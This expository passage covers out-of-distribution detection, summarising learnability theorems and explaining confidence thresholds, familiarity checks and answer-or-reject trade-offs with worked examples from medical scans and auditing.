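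Detecting unfamiliar inputs first would help, but no detector works for every kind. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), defines the task as learnable if, with enough training data, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whichever unfamiliar inputs appear from a given range.

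Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably is provably impossible if the range of possible data distributions is unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can then overlap. For example, every blurred scan in one hospital might show a known disease, while most blurred scans in another show an unknown one. If the training data are the same for both hospitals, the detector will be the same too, so it must handle blurred scans badly in one of them, and adding more scans of known diseases can't solve this.

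Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are far too many possible images for this to help much in practice.

Fang and colleagues find, however, that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, under which several of the impossible cases, but not all, become learnable. These theorems rule out a universal detector, but a detector can still work well on the unfamiliar inputs a system is likely to receive.

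### When is a threshold enough?

A confidence threshold is defensible on its own when inputs come from a stable source and someone regularly checks a sample of the answers. For example, a hospital could use a model on scans from one machine and send the least confident tenth to a specialist. This requires only that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. To promise that at least 80% of the remaining answers are right, the hospital also needs recent labels. If 85 of 100 sampled answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 77% to 91%. With 340 right out of 400, the range narrows to 81% to 88%, which supports the promise.

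A system needs a separate familiarity check when it may receive new classes, data from new places or measurements with no fixed maximum. For measurements, a limit on allowed values would reject a height of 20 metres. For images, the check could use the density of the features or their distance from the nearest class average. Engineers can set the cut-off without any unfamiliar examples, for instance by choosing a value that rejects 5% of familiar inputs. But they can't know in advance what share of unfamiliar inputs the check will catch, and it will miss those whose features overlap with those of familiar inputs.

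How the system should handle an input that fails the check depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kamath and colleagues argue that rejecting every unfamiliar question is too cautious, because their model got many of them right. If 45% of answers to such questions are right, a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses half a point, answering earns 0.175 points per question on average. If a mistake loses 4 points instead, answering loses 1.75 points on average, and rejecting all the unfamiliar questions is better unless another score can pick out the reliable answers.

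Language models also need a check on whether the question has an answer, since even a question about a famous person can contain a false premise.

The most demanding uses leave very little room for miscalibration. If the penalty for a mistake is 99 points, the best threshold is 0.99, and answers that are right 97% of the time lose an average of 2 points each. To be 95% sure that accuracy is above 99%, an auditor would need about 300 randomly sampled answers with no mistakes, and would have to repeat the audit whenever the source of the inputs changed.
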